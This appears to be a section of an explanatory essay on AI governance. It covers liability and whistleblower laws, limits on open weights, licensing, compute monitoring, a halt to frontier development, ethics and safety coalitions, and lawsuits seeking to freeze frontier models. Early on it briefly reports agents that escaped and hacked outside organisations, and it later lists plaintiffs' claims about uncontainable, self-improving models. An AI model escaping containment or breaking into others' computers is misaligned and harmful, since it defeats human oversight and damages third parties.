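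Reporting rules have at least two weaknesses. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and the nonprofits suing OpenAI say it took days to discover that its agents had escaped in July. It may also be unclear which incidents the law covers. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their agents hacked outside organisations, but that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies.

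### Liability and whistleblowers

Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to prevent it. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule would apply whether a chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide or an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers.

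However, liability is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $10 billion, so it has only a tenth of the incentive it should have to avoid the risk. Insurance may not fill the gap. The plaintiffs in the November suit cite a filing in which Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

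Liability can also fail for very small harms. Someone who loses $800 because of an unfair credit limit won't hire a lawyer unless many others join the case. Liability probably works best for harms between these extremes, such as a wrongful death, that are serious enough to sue over but whose damages the company can afford to pay.

Whistleblower protection helps regulators and the public learn what a company knows. Another California law that took effect in January 2026, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It protects only employees whose job involves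 managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

This law would not protect an engineer at the same company who discovered that its model rejected qualified women for jobs. California's general whistleblower law might protect her if she reasonably believed that the rejections were illegal. New York's audit rule has the opposite gap, since it covers only bias in hiring. Legislators could probably widen both laws without making either much less effective, so the laws differ in scope more because of who campaigned for each than because of any real conflict.

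### Measures that set the two sides against each other

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who has them can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take them back. Many safety researchers therefore want to limit the release of weights for models that could help people make biological weapons or attack computer networks. Such limits would hurt outside researchers, who can test an open model for bias without asking the company's permission. They would also hurt small businesses and poorer countries that don't want to depend on a few American companies.

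People harmed by AI today don't all have the same interest in whether model weights are released openly. A woman whose colleagues used an open image generator to make fake pornography of her might support limits on release as strongly as any biosecurity expert. Governments could restrict only the models that fail tests for the most dangerous abilities and guarantee researchers access to those models. But if the developer could choose which researchers got access, it would probably exclude its critics first.

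Licensing would require a company to get a government's permission before training or releasing a powerful model, so regulators could stop a dangerous project before it started. But a licence that costs $10 million a year would take 0.1 percent of revenue from a company with $10 billion in sales and all the revenue of a company with $10 million in sales. Critics of the 2023 extinction statement feared that the executives who signed it would benefit from rules like this. Exempting small companies helps, but a growing company would still face the full cost just as it became a serious rival.

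Governments can find out who is training large models by monitoring computing power. Brauner and Chan suggest that they could track when someone uses large amounts of it and for what purpose. California's whistleblower law counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many, so regulators could watch the biggest data centres and leave ordinary people alone.

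People who work on surveillance and civil liberties have reason to worry that monitoring of computing power could expand. As training methods improve, dangerous models will need less computing power, and regulators may want to monitor smaller users. Finding out what a computer is being used for is also much more intrusive than measuring how much electricity it draws. A government could also easily exempt its own military, which would not address the concerns of people worried about the strike on the school in Minab.

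A halt to frontier development would affect the most people. Patients might wait longer for new treatments, and companies and their investors would lose a lot of money. People harmed by today's systems might gain little, because a bank could keep using its unfair credit software even if OpenAI stopped training its next model. AI safety researchers are also divided over a halt, since some fear that only the careful companies would stop.

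Companies could reduce that danger by agreeing to stop together, but they would risk violating competition law. In September 2026, soon after several chief executives backed a slowdown, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, which could harm their paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). A government-ordered halt would largely avoid this problem, so companies that sincerely want a halt have a good reason to ask for legislation.

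### The argument from concentrated power

Some effective altruists argue that these disagreements matter less than they seem to, because both kinds of harm come from the same source. The argument, which dates from the months after GPT-4's release in 2023, runs roughly as follows:

1. A few AI companies can impose risks on everyone else without their consent.
2. This is dangerous whether AI is a "stochastic parrot" or close to superintelligence. Even a stupid system could cause a catastrophe if someone connected it to nuclear weapons.
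3. The remedy is also the same in both cases, namely to slow or stop the riskiest research, deflate the hype and put the companies under public control.
4. AI ethics and AI safety should therefore form a political coalition, even though they disagree about what AI can do.

Those who make this argument point out that fairly small coalitions have held back research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and that other coalitions have restricted genetically modified crops in some regions. They credit AI ethics with understanding the danger of corporate power earlier, and AI safety with urgency and an interest in regulating research before its products reach the public.

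The main objection is that how much AI development to oppose still depends on the size of the risk. Wind farms harm wildlife, but few people conclude that we should stop building them. If AI poses no threat of extinction, its benefits might easily outweigh its harms, and trying to block it in general would be a mistake. The obvious remedy for the nuclear risk is to keep AI away from nuclear weapons.

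A hypothetical example shows where this objection applies. Suppose audits cost 5 units and prevent 10 units of present harm, while a halt forfeits 200 units of benefits and prevents 20 units of present harm. If catastrophic risk is large, audits prevent a further 100 units of expected harm and a halt prevents a further 1,000.

| Policy | Net benefit if catastrophic risk is negligible | Net benefit if catastrophic risk is large |
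|---|---|---|
| Audits | +5 | +105 |
| Halt | −180 | +820 |

People who disagree completely about extinction can both support the audits but not the halt. A coalition is therefore easiest to hold together when it asks for policies that present harms or extinction risk would each justify alone. The argument's defenders reply that they are addressing people who already think the risks are too high. Many people in both fields do think so, but someone can think the risks are high enough to justify an audit and not a halt.

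The claim about a common source is also only partly true. A tax office ruined Dutch families, and a bank set the women's unfairly low credit limits. Stricter control of OpenAI would not have helped either group.

Critics also warn that members of a coalition may weaken their goals or stop saying things that would embarrass their allies. Defenders answer that groups can cooperate on particular campaigns without merging, and that each would learn from the other. Critics further object that governments seldom give up a technology they consider vital to national security, and both the United States and China see AI that way. In 2023 one could reply that the largest general-purpose models might have little military value, but that reply is much weaker now that the US military has used AI to help select targets in Iran.

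### Conferences, declarations and coalitions

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Stuart Russell helped to found, tries to bring the two research communities together. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. A shared conference is a sensible response to the finding that papers in one field hardly ever engage with the other. Researchers can attend without changing their priorities, but that also means the association can't make them act on what they hear.

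*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, sets out 33 principles. Its signatories want to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports building it. They also want chatbots tested before release for their effects on suicidal users, legal liability for developers, independent oversight and no AI monopolies. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, lists supporters who agree on little else, including Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and American trade unions.

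The most surprising name may be Meredith Whittaker, who once called existential risk a "ghost story". Her signature appears alongside those of Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who take the risk seriously. Whittaker may not have changed her mind, because someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible can still want to stop companies from racing to build it.

The declaration's aims are popular. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published with it, 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. Respondents didn't have to give anything up to agree, so the poll is little guide to what trade-offs they would accept. But the results give politicians no obvious reason to choose one aim over the other.

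Both sides had to compromise. None of the 33 principles mentions discrimination, the best-known concern of AI ethics, perhaps because a coalition that includes both Bannon and the Progressive Democrats of America could not have agreed on the wording. The principles also omit the exploited workers whom Gebru and colleagues wrote about in 2023, though they do include a right to have personal data deleted from training sets. AI safety advocates got their ban on superintelligence, but had to accept a principle against monopolies that could make strict licensing harder to defend.

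Some of the disagreements have only been postponed. Project Liberty Institute, a technology policy group, signed with a note that the provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration". Companies are also likely to lobby especially hard on both subjects.

Several of the best-known groups that work on present harms are not among the signatories, including Data & Society, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Timnit Gebru's research institute. All three belong to a separate coalition listed by the AI Now Institute, together with civil rights, disability and environmental groups. But at least three organisations, including the Economic Security Project, signed and also joined that coalition.

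The Pro-Human AI Coalition began on 15 September 2026, a week after Jacob Coxon's posts, with more than 50 member organisations, according to Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). It plans to coordinate policy campaigns, design safer and more open AI systems, and work with countries other than the United States and China. Its steering committee includes the Future of Life Institute and the Omidyar Network, one of the foundations in Humanity AI, so it connects funders from each side. The coalition is less than three months old and has produced mostly plans. Its promise of systems that are both "safe" and "open" will be hard to keep if its members have to vote on releasing the weights of a dangerous model.

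### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. The four were Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. All but the Irreplaceable Education Fund had signed the declaration in March. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) describes them as online safety and consumer groups, yet they sued over the danger of losing control of AI.

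Their case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the plaintiffs consider unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- trying to build superintelligence or artificial general intelligence
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
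- deploying models that their developers may be unable to contain

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or comfort of the community. To show that the companies know about the danger, the plaintiffs quote company leaders, including Dario Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". The same kind of evidence would support the first premise of a charge of recklessness.

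Private plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. That is probably why the four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. A court might doubt that this is enough to justify stopping an industry and might prefer to leave that decision to legislators. Law360's headline *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* suggests that lawyers were already sceptical in September about whether anyone could sue before a disaster.

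By mid-November no court had ruled on the case. So far the suit has drawn publicity and put the executives' warnings into a court record. Even a complete victory would do little for people harmed by existing products, because the plaintiffs want to block new models. The consumer groups have therefore staked some of their credibility on a danger many of their usual allies consider exaggerated. AI safety advocates who support the suit risk a defeat that companies could cite for years, and may lose whatever influence they had inside the laboratories.

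Some states are pursuing both aims in the same lawsuit. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children. In September, it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. These states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from building self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

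These suits have an advantage over the nonprofits' case because they start with people who have already been hurt. Their weakness is the link between injury and remedy, since a judge could agree that ChatGPT harmed a teenager and still see no reason to restrict research on self-improvement. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). But after Florida made the request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The company was under pressure from many directions that month, so the pause can't be attributed to Florida alone.
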